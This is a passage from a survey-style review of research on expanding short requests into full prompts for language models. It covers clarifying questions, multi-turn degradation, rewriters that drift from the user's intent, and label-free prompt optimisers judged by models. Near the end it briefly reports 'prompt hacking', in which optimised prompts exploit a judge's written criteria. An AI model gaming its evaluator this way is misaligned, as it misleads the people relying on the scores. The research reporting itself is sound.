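*Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) identifies three gaps that people face when they write a prompt: deciding what the task should be, knowing how to give instructions for it, and knowing what to expect from the model. The second gap is the easiest for an expander to fill. With the first, the person may not have decided what they want, in which case the expander has no intention to recover.

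Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They found 203 cases where someone had reworded a question after reading the answer, and in 176 of them the final question contained new information. The first version of those 176 had lacked scope in 45 per cent of cases, precise terminology in 37 per cent and preferences in 33 per cent, with some lacking more than one. The researchers were already dissatisfied enough to try again, and there were only three of them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often requests in general are incomplete. They do suggest which gaps to look for first. People may struggle to supply precise terminology because they often turn to a research agent when they don't know the field.

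### Listing failures and reading outputs

The easiest way to find missing requirements is to ask a model what could go wrong. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to list behaviours whose absence would annoy users, such as reminders and warnings, and to phrase each one so that a program or a model could check it. They then removed near-duplicates and anything too specific, and let people choose from the rest. This last step matters because the model can only suggest what users tend to want. A person can quickly reject irrelevant requirements and may recognise one they would not have thought to write.

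Error analysis starts from actual outputs. The researchers ran the task on a sample of inputs with three smaller models, had GPT-4o criticise the results, and turned the criticisms into general requirements, which made up 41.7 per cent of the final list. By the same 98 per cent standard, models met these requirements without being told in only 21.5 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for requirements from the brainstorm. The rate is lower partly because the method starts from what models got wrong, but those are also the requirements most worth adding to a prompt.

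A person who reads the outputs instead may need a lot of them. Let p be the probability that a given output reveals the missing requirement. It is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies to the input, that the output violates it, and that the reader notices. To find the requirement with probability s, the reader needs

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

outputs, if they are independent. Yang and colleagues take a requirement that applies to a fifth of inputs, fails half the time when it applies, and never escapes the reader. Then p is 0.1, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 29 outputs. If the reader overlooks half the violations, it takes 59.

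Better-chosen inputs quickly reduce the number of outputs needed. If the brainstorm has suggested that foreign travel may cause trouble, the developer can test only foreign trips. If a requirement applies to all of them and the model fails to meet it half the time, five outputs have about a 97 per cent chance of including a failure. The two methods therefore work best together, because the developer can use the list to choose inputs and then check the outputs to see which of the listed failures really happen.

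### Choosing a question

Only the user knows some of the missing information, so the system has to ask for it. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit of information on average, because its answer can't be more uncertain than a fair coin toss. To choose a question, the system can estimate how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, average those reductions weighted by how likely each answer is, and ask the question with the highest average.

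Suppose someone asks a system to plan a week in China, and the system assigns probability one half to a business trip, one quarter to a family holiday and one quarter to a student trip. The entropy is 1.5 bits. Asking "Is this for business?" splits the probability evenly and removes one bit on average. "Are you bringing children?" removes only about 0.81 bits, because the answer is probably no. An open question, "Who is going, and why?", could remove all 1.5 bits, though the user would have to type a little more.

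In the 20-requirement example, settling any 4 of the 16 open points raises the probability of a perfect result only from about 19 to 28 per cent, because the model is equally likely to guess each point correctly. The Carnegie Mellon results suggest that real defaults are much more uneven. If the model has a 98 per cent chance of guessing each of 12 requirements correctly and a 70 per cent chance for each of the other 4, the probability of a perfect result is again about 19 per cent. Four questions that settle the doubtful requirements would then raise it to 78 per cent, while four questions about the safer ones would raise it to only 20 per cent.

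Uncertainty alone is still a poor guide to when a system should ask, since it may be completely unsure whether the user prefers British or American spelling when the user hardly cares. A better rule also considers how much harm a wrong guess would do. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* points out that an agent acting through external tools can make irreversible mistakes. In such cases, it may be worth asking even when the agent is fairly sure of its guess.

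The user must also be able to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this using software bug reports. When they had GPT-5 rewrite real reports to omit some details, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Details of the error seemed to help the agent most, although the uncertainty ranges overlap too much for a firm ranking. They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the most useful ones, but the paper's table and text give the figures for error details and expected behaviour the opposite way round, so that claim is unreliable.

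Good questions in their study were about things a user could observe, such as the address shown in an error message, while bad ones were about the program's internal state. The researchers trained a small model to prefer questions that were both useful and answerable. Its questions helped the coding agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked 3.0 per report instead of 5.1. The "user" was another model with access to the complete report, and most people who report a fault have less patience and less information.

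Asking the user more questions soon stops helping. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents could question the user before translating a request into a database query. With a target of ten questions, they asked on average 4.8 that matched a real ambiguity, 2.9 about unimportant matters and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. But without a target, they stopped asking while ambiguities remained.

### Whether models ask at all

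Most models seem to answer ambiguous questions rather than ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models a thousand short factual questions, over half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity without showing it. That may overstate what the models know, because many of them also labelled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. None of the models tested is newer than GPT-4.1.

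Newer systems do better in some settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. So a deployed agent does ask, but these figures don't measure how often it should have asked and didn't. Wen and colleagues tested research agents, including GPT-5.4, on incomplete questions, and the agents most often proceeded with no sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those reports tended to lose more quality than the ones where the agent noticed nothing, probably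 because the gaps were worse.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt is apparently not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either questioned every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They instead train the model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed second model assigns to the correct answer.

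### When the details arrive one at a time

Asking the user questions spreads a request over several messages, which causes another problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is about a boy making snowballs for a snowball fight. The first message asks only how long until he is ready, and later messages add his speed, his target and the fact that some snowballs melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models, in more than 200,000 conversations overall.

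Models performed 39 per cent worse on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it complete. Models that received all the pieces at once as a list kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models had not become much less able, since scores in their best runs fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own early mistakes. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the effect.

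Repeating the information in the same conversation recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when given the complete instruction and 59.1 when given it in pieces. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the average to 76.6, while giving the same list at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend that a user whose conversation has gone wrong gather everything into one message and start again. An expander that asks questions can do this automatically by collecting the answers first and passing the target model a single prompt.

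Newer models still have the problem, though perhaps less severely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test and found a loss of 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. They also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected about half of the failures but turned 15 per cent of the successes into failures, so a model's earlier replies sometimes help it. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a small Llama model on split instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent.

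All this work relies on simulated users who know exactly what they want and eventually say all of it. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than simulated ones, but few real people give information in such small pieces.

### Turning complaints into rules

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe a good one. Google's software library Model Alignment turns such feedback into prompt text. In one workflow, the user criticises or edits an output, and a model writes a guideline based on that feedback. The user can collect several guidelines, add some by hand, and have the model rewrite the prompt to follow them. In the other workflow, the model revises the prompt directly, using the original prompt, the output and the user's criticism. The second workflow is quicker, but the first produces a list of guidelines that people can read, debate and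 reuse.

The difficult step is generalising from a complaint to a rule. If a traveller complains that an itinerary crosses the city twice in one day, the rule might be to group each day's visits by district, to limit travelling time, or to plan fewer visits. The model will choose whichever seems most usual, so it should show the user the rule before adding it to the prompt. After twenty complaints, the prompt is as crowded as the ones on which GPT-4o and Llama began to miss requirements, and somebody has to merge or delete some of the rules.

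### Requirements that people discover late

A serious objection to all these methods is that some requirements don't exist in anyone's mind until an output breaks them. One person who automates tasks with language models says the most common failure is that the model gets a detail wrong that the person had never realised could go wrong. A commenter added that writing a prompt can expose hidden assumptions. The commenter wanted clearer voices in a video stream, worked out what to ask for, and found that the request already contained most of the answer. If an expander writes the prompt, people may not do this thinking.

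The usual reply, which Maxwell gave in the README dispute, is that drafts are quick to produce, so people can look at one, see what they dislike and try again. This works well for requirements that apply to every output, such as tone, because the first draft shows whether they are met. It also works for someone who needs a single result, since a person planning a weekend at home doesn't need a rule about visas. It is harder for a developer whose prompt will serve thousands of strangers, because models are worst at guessing requirements that apply only in some cases, and a few drafts are least likely to reveal them.

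A draft that takes seconds to generate can take much longer to read, and the reader of a long research report may reach the end before noticing that it covers the wrong country. Short drafts, outlines and lists of assumptions reveal such mistakes sooner, but only to readers who know what they wanted. Someone new to a subject may approve a draft that an expert would have rejected, in which case neither showing them a draft nor asking them a question will recover the missing requirement.

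## Expanding a short description into a full prompt

Someone who wants a prompt written may supply only a sentence about the task. Some prompt-writing systems need other material. For example, *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (Chowdhury, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works from eight to ten pairs of inputs and outputs, with no task description. A system that receives only that sentence can't learn anything more about the user, but it can spell out what the sentence implies, add instructions that help with most tasks, and guess the rest.

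### The steps of an expansion

An expander usually begins by sorting the request into parts. *Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce tool that uses a strong model such as GPT-4o for this. The model separates the task from its rules, examples, context and output format, and drafts whatever the user left out. It also identifies the task's input and output, which for sentiment analysis would be a text and a label such as "positive".

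The next step is to choose prompting techniques, which are general ways of wording a request, such as asking the model to reason step by step. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) describes a system that groups tasks by similarity of meaning and uses a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe each group. Gemini then picks three or four techniques per group from a list of 15. Each selection must include a role for the answering model, an emotional stimulus (such as mild pressure to do well) and a method of reasoning. When a user describes a new task, the system finds the group with the closest description and gives that group's techniques to the model that writes the prompt. The system relies on Gemini's selections, and nobody measures whether the techniques work for each group.

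Then the expander writes the prompt, typically with a role, steps, constraints and an output format. Ikenoue and colleagues show two prompts generated for the same task, arithmetic with invented operators. One comes from Anthropic's prompt generator, which also starts from a description of the task and the goal. That prompt has the rules restated with small examples, a list of five steps, a warning about brackets and a "scratchpad" for the working. The adaptive method's prompt gives the model the role of a "distinguished Professor of Formal Logic and Symbolic Computation". It includes instructions to analyse the difficulties, plan and then calculate, and ends with a statement that the task is a rigorous test of the model's abilities.

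Promptomatix also generates between 30 and 300 test inputs, depending on how thorough the user wants it to be, and picks a measure of success. It can then try several prompts on these inputs and keep the best. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may miss unusual cases and reflect the biases of the model that wrote it. A model that leaves visas out when it expands a travel prompt may also fail to generate a test case with a traveller who needs one.

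*REPROMPT* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) imitates requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a customer needs. One agent interviews another about the components of the program, its core functions, optional features and appearance. The interviewer turns the interview record into a draft specification, a third agent converts this into an ordered list of programming tasks, and a fourth criticises the list. The system repeats each stage until the user confirms the result. This confirmation is essential because the agent answering the interview questions is also a model, and without a person to correct them, its answers are only guesses.

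### One request and its expansion

In this invented example, the owner of a bicycle repair shop writes, "Answer our customers' emails." An expander might return the prompt below, though it wouldn't normally add the second column.

| Line of the expanded prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| You answer emails from customers of a bicycle repair shop. | Restatement, if the expander knows the business |
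| Before writing, list every question in the email, and answer each one. | General good practice |
| Don't state a price or a date unless it appears in the information provided. | General good practice |
| Write in a warm, informal tone. | Guess about the user |
| Keep the reply under 120 words. | Guess about the user |
| If the customer describes a fault, offer a free inspection. | Guess about the user |
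| Don't explain how to repair brakes at home. | Guess about the user |
| Return only the text of the email, ready to send. | Guess about how the owner will use it |

The owner supplied only the content of the first line, except for the words "bicycle repair shop", which must come from somewhere else, such as a company profile. The good-practice lines are fairly safe to add, but they may help as little as the general instruction did in the mathematics test by Yu and colleagues.

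Some of these guesses could do much more harm than others. An overly informal reply is slightly embarrassing, but offering a free inspection to everyone who mentions a squeak could use up a mechanic's week. Yet all eight lines sound equally confident, and a helpful shop might offer a free inspection. A tester who reads a few replies may like them better because they include the offer.

A similar problem arises with output formats. If another program has to read the replies, even a well-written change to the format can leave it unable to do so. Shi and colleagues tried leaving a fixed document template out of the rewriting and adding it back afterwards. A model judged the resulting documents clearer and slightly more complete, but a little less coherent. Shi and colleagues recommend showing the expander the template but keeping it as a separate component.

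### What the tests measured

The four systems start from similar material, but their tests have little in common.

| System | What it takes in | Test tasks | What carried out the prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generator | Description of the task | 23 reasoning tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Program that checks answers |
| Adaptive selection | Description, plus the prepared groups and techniques | The same 23 tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same program |
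| Promptomatix | Description of the task | Five standard language datasets | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Automatic measures |
| REprompt | One-line request or existing system prompt | 20 small games and tools | YouWare, which builds apps from text | Human testers; a model for planning documents |

Ikenoue and colleagues took their tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Both generators received each task's README, a fuller description than most people would write. The baseline prompt was the problem plus an instruction to think step by step and answer in a fixed form. Over ten runs, the adaptive method averaged 28.0 per cent correct, Anthropic's generator 24.7 and the baseline 23.9.

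Most of the difference comes from one task, Object Counting, in which the model has to track who owns what through a long story of gains and losses. The adaptive prompt scored 70.0 per cent on it, against 12.5 for Anthropic's and 10.8 for the baseline. Without that task, the adaptive method's lead shrinks to 0.8 points over Anthropic's generator and 1.5 over the baseline.

These scores also leave out answers in the wrong form, including those that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The longer prompts often produced more of these answers. On "who owns the zebra" logic puzzles, 19 per cent of answers to the adaptive prompt were unusable, compared with 1 per cent for the baseline. If such answers are counted as wrong and Object Counting is again left out, the adaptive method and Anthropic's generator both average 24.6 and the baseline 24.2. The effects on individual tasks were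 much larger, in both directions. For example, the adaptive prompt cut the score for recognising geometric shapes from 33.6 to 17.6 per cent. Someone with a single task to automate can't tell from these results whether expanding the prompt will help.

For Promptomatix, Murthy and colleagues report the average of two runs per dataset. The tool had the best score in classification and summarisation, but AdalFlow, an optimiser that needs more manual configuration, did better in question answering, mathematics and sentence writing. A hand-written prompt with four examples came close to Promptomatix on most tasks, with 0.731 against 0.732 in mathematics, and fell clearly behind only in classification, with 0.746 against 0.858. These results come from the mode that searches for a good prompt using invented examples. The comparison doesn't cover the default mode, which rewrites the request in a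 single pass.

A smaller experiment in the same paper varied the penalty for long prompts. Thirty short prompts with a typical length of 11 scored 84.8 on average. Expanding them to a length of 29 raised the score to 89.1, but a length of 16.5 was enough for 89.0. Almost all the benefit came from the first few additions, which is a good reason not to expand simple requests into two-page prompts.

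REprompt's test comes closest to ordinary use, because its inputs are requests such as "I want a snake game". Shi and colleagues had YouWare build ten games and ten tools from four kinds of prompt: the bare request, a more detailed version written with a simple rewriting prompt, a specification from the multi-agent system MetaGPT, and REprompt's version. Testers then tried the programs and filled in a standard usability questionnaire. For the games, overall satisfaction averaged 3.1 out of 7 with the bare request, 4.4 with MetaGPT, 5.4 with the simple rewrite and 6.3 with REprompt. For the tools, all four averages were between 6.1 and 6.5. REprompt's was the highest, but one of the other rewriting methods beat it on usability, on information and on the interface.

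The improvement in games is large, but 72 per cent of it comes from snake, minesweeper, noughts and crosses, and the sliding puzzle. The bare request scored 1 or 2 on these and REprompt scored 7. A score of 1 for noughts and crosses suggests that the program didn't work. The paper gives one score per game and method, so a faulty build may be partly bad luck. The simple rewrite also avoided most of these failures and achieved more than two thirds of REprompt's gain without an interview or a critic.

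### An earlier trial with pictures

Google researchers had tried expansion on a larger scale with image generators. In 2023 these often needed odd phrases such as "35mm" or "trending on artstation" to produce attractive pictures, and several pictures from one short prompt tended to look alike. In *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Datta, Ku and colleagues set out to train a model to turn a short query into several detailed prompts. They needed many short queries paired with good long prompts, so they started with the long prompts and derived the short queries from them.

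The researchers began with 120,000 attractive images. A scoring program had selected 80,000 from web collections, and the other 40,000 were generated pictures that users had voted for. Software wrote a long prompt for each image by captioning it and adding words for its style. A language model then shortened each prompt in stages, down to queries as brief as "hope" for a picture of a tunnel with a light at the far end. This produced 600,000 pairs of queries and prompts, which the researchers used to train a small language model to expand queries into prompts. They then tested its expansions on Google's image generator, Imagen, and trained it further on those whose pictures matched both the query and the expanded prompt well.

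Raters saw two pictures side by side, one made from the original query and one from an expansion. When asked which picture matched the query better, they judged 70 per cent of the pairs equivalent and split the rest evenly between the two sides. When they had to choose the more attractive picture, they chose the further-trained model's only slightly more than half the time, and about 52 per cent of the time for the type of query where its share was lowest. The preference was stronger when raters first picked the best of four pictures from each side, presumably because a more varied set is more likely to include a very good picture. An automatic measure of variety also rose, but by less than its usual spread.

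Datta and colleagues did not expect the pictures to match the user's intent any better, and aimed only to keep any loss as small as possible. Their test could detect only part of such a loss, because many of the queries were shortened captions rather than requests from people who wanted a particular picture. Raters could therefore check only whether the picture matched the words.

### When the expansion changes the request

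Rewriting a prompt can improve its wording but change the request. *Self-Instructed Derived Prompt Generation Meets In-Context Learning* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from earlier methods, mainly BPO, a model trained to rewrite prompts. A request for the health benefits of green tea became one about antioxidants and cancer. "Tell me about Hong Kong" became a question about the city's response to COVID-19, and a request for any mobile app idea became a request for a diet planner.

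Four experts compared original and rewritten prompts. They found that BPO kept the user's intent in 75.2 per cent of cases, and PAS, which adds text to the user's prompt, in 82.5 per cent. Li and colleagues' own rewriter reached 86.3 per cent, but the experts found a new bias or assumption in 17.9 per cent of its prompts. All these rewriters are small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

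Li and colleagues' training method helps explain why drift persists. Their rewriter changes a prompt x into x′, a second model answers x′ with y′, and a reward model scores how well y′ answers x′. This score leaves out the original x, so a rewriter that replaces a broad question with a narrower one can still get the top score if the narrower question gets a good answer. A separate penalty keeps the rewriter from moving too far from the model it started as, but it doesn't check individual rewrites against their originals.

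Their remedy is to keep the original prompt. The system answers the rewritten prompt first, then gives the model that prompt and answer as an example and asks it to answer the original in the same manner. On 80 general questions, with GPT-4 answering and GPT-4 judging, this beat the plain prompt in 90.0 per cent of cases and lost in 3.8. The replies were also about a third longer on average, and the judge may have preferred them partly for that, although it was told to ignore length. The example can also make the reply stray from the request. When someone typed "number one song pick", the final reply proposed five songs and discussed what makes a song iconic. Li and colleagues report that the method doesn't yet suit mathematics or programming, where the model struggles to produce good examples similar to the question.

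A consistency check compares the expansion with the request and flags anything missing, contradictory or narrower. It would probably catch the green tea and Hong Kong rewrites, which drop most of what the user asked for. It can't determine whether the bicycle shop offers free inspections, because that line is compatible with the request and may be correct. The critic in REprompt checks for completeness and correctness, among other things. When Shi and colleagues removed it, the combined score for one type of planning document fell from 12.85 to 12.5 out of 15, while the other type stayed at 12.65. Those scores measure the quality of the documents, so they are only weak evidence about faithfulness to the user.

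Only the owner can confirm or reject such a guess. If the prompt came with a separate list of assumptions, like the one in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, the owner could quickly delete the free inspection. REprompt requires approval of a complete specification at every stage, which takes much more reading, and people who have to approve many pages will probably start approving them unread.

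Offering several versions works well for pictures, because a user can compare four at a glance and choose one to expand further. If a request has four equally likely meanings, a single expansion is right a quarter of the time. Four expansions, one for each meaning, are sure to include the right one, and the user's choice supplies two bits of information. Four long prompts would be tedious to compare, so with text it is better to show four short sample replies. The versions must differ on the points that matter. Four emails that all offer a free inspection and differ only in tone would hide the guess that could cost the user money, which is the offer itself.

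### Whether better models need expansion

If a model already does well with a short request, an expander has little to add. YouWare's calculator scored 7 out of 7 for satisfaction with the bare request and with all three longer versions. As models improve, more requests should turn out like the calculator and fewer like the noughts and crosses game, which scored 1. Yang and colleagues' finding that models often meet unstated requirements supports this view.

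There is little direct evidence on whether the gains shrink with newer models. Shi and colleagues repeated one of their document tests with different underlying models, replacing one agent's expert-written system prompt with REprompt's version. Averaged over six measures on a five-point scale, scores rose by more than 0.2 points with Qwen2.5-Max, 0.12 with GPT-4 and 0.10 with GPT-5. The gain was smallest with GPT-5, but almost the same with GPT-4, which is more than two years older. With 20 documents per measure, a gain of 0.10 points is equivalent to the judge, also a language model, giving two documents one more point each. These results don't establish that gains shrink, and they come from improving an expert's prompt, which left less room for improvement than a one-line request would.

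Improvements in models will probably affect each kind of added line differently. Instructions to plan first or check each step lose their value once a model does these things by default, and on a model that already reasons at length they may only use up space for the answer. Better models should also guess better what a typical bicycle shop wants, but they still won't know whether this particular shop charges for inspections. A more convincing expansion may also make the owner less likely to check it.

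## Using examples and unlabelled data to write the prompt

The owner of the bicycle shop can give an expander more than a one-line request. Suppose the shop's inbox holds 2,000 old emails, and the owner writes the desired reply to five of them. Those five emails, paired with their replies, are labelled examples, and the other 1,995 are unlabelled. Semi-supervised learning uses both kinds, usually with far more unlabelled examples because labelling takes a person's time.

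The five replies give an expander information about this particular owner that isn't in the request, such as whether inspections are free. The 2,000 emails reveal much less about the owner's wishes, but they show which situations the prompt must cover. If 2 per cent of them concern warranties, five emails picked at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while the whole inbox contains about 40. The inbox would therefore show that the prompt needs a line about warranties, but the owner would have to supply what the line should say.

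### Groups that match the labels and groups that don't

Semi-supervised learning depends on the structure of the unlabelled data matching the distinction the user cares about. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 emails by their vocabulary into 500 about brakes and 500 about tyres. The owner then labels one email from each group with the name of the mechanic who should answer it. If one mechanic handles all the brakes and the other all the tyres, those two labels are enough to assign all 1,000 emails correctly.

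Now suppose the owner labels the brake email "urgent" and the tyre email "can wait", but half the emails in each group are urgent. If the program extends the labels as before, it marks every brake email urgent and is right only half the time. Another 10,000 unlabelled emails would make the groups clearer but wouldn't make the answers more accurate. A few more labels would expose the mistake if somebody compared them with the program's answers.

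### Several prompts that label the data together

In *Scalable Prompt Generation for Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, Zhou, Maharjan and Liu (2023) tested semi-supervised learning on naming a text's topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks. Each prompt adds a blank to the text, and the model's guess for the blank determines the category. In an earlier method, people wrote several such prompts for each task. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with soft prompts, which contain adjustable tokens learned from the labelled examples. They made the prompts differ by varying the number of these tokens or by putting a different labelled example in each prompt.

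The researchers trained one copy of the model with each prompt, using as few as one labelled example per category. Each copy then estimated the probability of each category for 20,000 to 100,000 unlabelled texts. They averaged these estimates and trained a final classifier to reproduce the averages.

Across five datasets, the version with different labelled examples averaged 73.2 per cent accuracy, against 71.4 for handwritten prompts and 68.7 for a learned prompt without unlabelled texts. A single learned prompt with the unlabelled texts reached 72.3, so the unlabelled texts probably contributed more than the variety of prompts. On news topics, the unlabelled texts helped most when labels were scarce. They raised accuracy from 62.2 to 83.5 per cent with one labelled example per category, but only from 88.0 to 88.8 with twenty. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and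 Content Moderation* (2025) reports gains of 4 to 5 per cent from unlabelled data when a classifier of harmful prompts had only 200 labelled examples. On one dataset, the benefit disappeared as the amount of data grew.

With one labelled example per category, the method failed on one of the sentence-pair datasets. Its accuracy was 36.1 per cent, and guessing among the three categories would give about 33. Zhou and colleagues suspect the randomly chosen examples were to blame. With twenty examples per category, unlabelled texts raised accuracy on the same dataset from 41.9 to 64.0 per cent, so the method can work on this task. The final classifier learns from the copies' labels, so it does poorly when those labels are little better than guesses.

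The user doesn't get a prompt they can read or edit, although the title mentions prompt generation. The learned tokens are strings of numbers, and the final classifier runs without them.

### Inferring the instruction from the answer

A person may find it easier to supply good outputs than to describe them. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to train models to follow instructions. The researchers first trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to predict the instruction from the answer. They then used it to predict instructions for 502,000 passages from the web. For a passage on pruning roses, for example, such a model might predict "Explain how to prune roses."

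The method assumes that some web passages would make good answers to instructions, and that a model can work out those instructions. Many pairs were poor, so a model trained on the original 3,200 pairs rated each one from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues kept about 42,000 pairs that scored at least 4.5, trained a better model on them, and repeated the rating and training. Adding more pairs without this selection did not improve the model. Their largest model trained with selection beat an older OpenAI model in 83.7 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4 as judge. Another model of the same size, trained on about 9,000 labelled examples, beat the same OpenAI model in 71.8 per cent.

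The selected instructions averaged 115 characters and the passages 1,663, so the result is a large collection of short specifications, each paired with a long output it might lead to. Maxwell had wanted to get such pairs from READMEs and code. But whoever wrote a passage about roses also chose a tone, a level of detail and what to leave out, and hardly any of this appears in a short instruction. A model trained on these pairs learns how web authors typically fill the gaps, which may differ from what a particular user wants. The method also changes the model's weights and does not give the user a prompt.

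### Running a model in reverse

Someone with a few good outputs could instead try to infer a reusable prompt from them. A forum participant asked whether a language model could run backwards, predicting the text that came before a desired output. Another replied that this already worked in CogView, an image generator that can learn to caption images as well as draw them from captions. An ordinary model without such training could try every possible preceding token, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this would be about 50,000 times slower than writing forwards.

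One commenter objected that a reversed model would look for the wrong thing. By Bayes' rule,

P(prompt | answer) = P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(answer).

The user wants a prompt that makes the answer likely, meaning a high P(answer | prompt). P(answer) is the same for every candidate prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But a reversed model also favours prompts with a high P(prompt), which are the ones common in ordinary text. The user will supply the prompt themselves, so they have no reason to care how common it is.

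Suppose the prompt "Reply to this customer" has a probability of 1 in 100 and produces the owner's preferred reply once in 1,000 attempts. A detailed prompt has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but produces that reply once in 10 attempts. Multiplying the two probabilities for each prompt gives 1 in 100,000 for the vague one and 1 in a million for the detailed one. The reversed model therefore ranks the vague prompt ten times higher, although the detailed prompt is a hundred times as likely to produce the reply.

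The commenter's other reason was that a single answer does not identify a task. Given "Barack Obama", a reversed model might produce a question about who held a particular seat in the Illinois Senate in 2002, which fits the answer but is useless as a general prompt.

Using several answers helps with both problems. If the owner supplies two replies and the probabilities above apply to each, the detailed prompt is ten times more probable than the vague one. The commenter noted that combining answers would need an unusual way of generating text. Another participant expected large models to manage anyway, reasoning that a prompt the model keeps inferring from different examples is probably good, and that even a poor guess could start a search. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

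P(prompt) is also more useful than the objection implies. If only P(answer | prompt) counted, the best prompt for a given answer would quote the whole answer and tell the model to repeat it. A reversed model would rank this prompt low because it is long and improbable.

### Writing prompts from unlabelled inputs

Earlier prompt optimisers such as APE scored each candidate prompt on labelled examples. Several newer methods replace the labels with a judge, a model that compares outputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) runs two prompts on the same unlabelled input, and a judge picks the better output. The method uses the record of wins to choose which prompts to compare next, and a model periodically rewrites the leading prompt to add new candidates. Among the label-free methods compared, it was the most accurate on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a task that involves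 tracking seven shuffled objects, it reached 64.1 per cent accuracy, almost ten points above the next best.

The result depends on whether the judge can recognise a right answer. On a task about geometric shapes, Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 59 per cent of the time when two prompts led to different answers. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose among the candidate prompts, accuracy on this task differed by 11.4 points from that of the prompt the judge chose. This version is close to semi-supervised prompt writing, since it uses unlabelled inputs to guide the search and labels to choose the final prompt. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose correctly 87 per cent of the time.

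*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also compares prompts without labels, but organises the revisions as a tree so that the search can return to an earlier version. A final tournament on new inputs picks the winner from the five most promising prompts. With GPT-4o-mini, the winning prompts averaged 69.3 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for a standard step-by-step prompt and 66.6 for the best of the methods that used labels. The figures for the methods that used labels come from an earlier paper. The same prompts averaged 91.4 per cent with GPT-5, only 0.7 points above the duel method.

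A method without labels can compete on these benchmarks because the questions have right answers that the judge can often identify. But a judge comparing two emails has no information about this shop's owner, so it can't tell whether inspections are free and may well choose the email that offers a free one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises for the judge's standard of quality and may favour a style the judge prefers. The tests of UPA on open-ended writing have the same weakness, because a model decides the winner there too. With GPT-5, that model chose the UPA version over the reply to the bare request in 55.0 per cent of writing comparisons and 68.3 per cent of humanities comparisons.

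A user can give the judge more information by writing down what counts as good. The method in *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) requires only a starting prompt and criteria in ordinary language. On six of nine tasks, it did nearly as well without labels as with them. But the criteria are a short specification that may leave out what matters, and the method can produce prompts that exploit them. The researchers found this "prompt hacking" in 37 per cent of cases with their method and 86 per cent with TextGrad, an earlier optimiser.

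Unlabelled inputs can also supply text for the prompt itself. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) have a model answer each unlabelled question several times and measure the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when they all agree. The method puts the reasoning from low-entropy questions into the prompt as worked examples. It brought small gains on two sets of mathematics problems and made results worse on a third, while a fourth left no room for improvement. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for a label, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

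*Unlabeled Data Improves Fine-Grained Image Zero-shot Classification with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses unlabelled pictures to improve a prompt that asks for image descriptions. A prompt scores well if the model can match each picture to its own description rather than to another picture's. This should encourage descriptions of fine detail, but the detail has to be relevant to the classification. If the user wants to sort birds by species and the photographs differ most in their backgrounds, a prompt that asks about backgrounds could score well.

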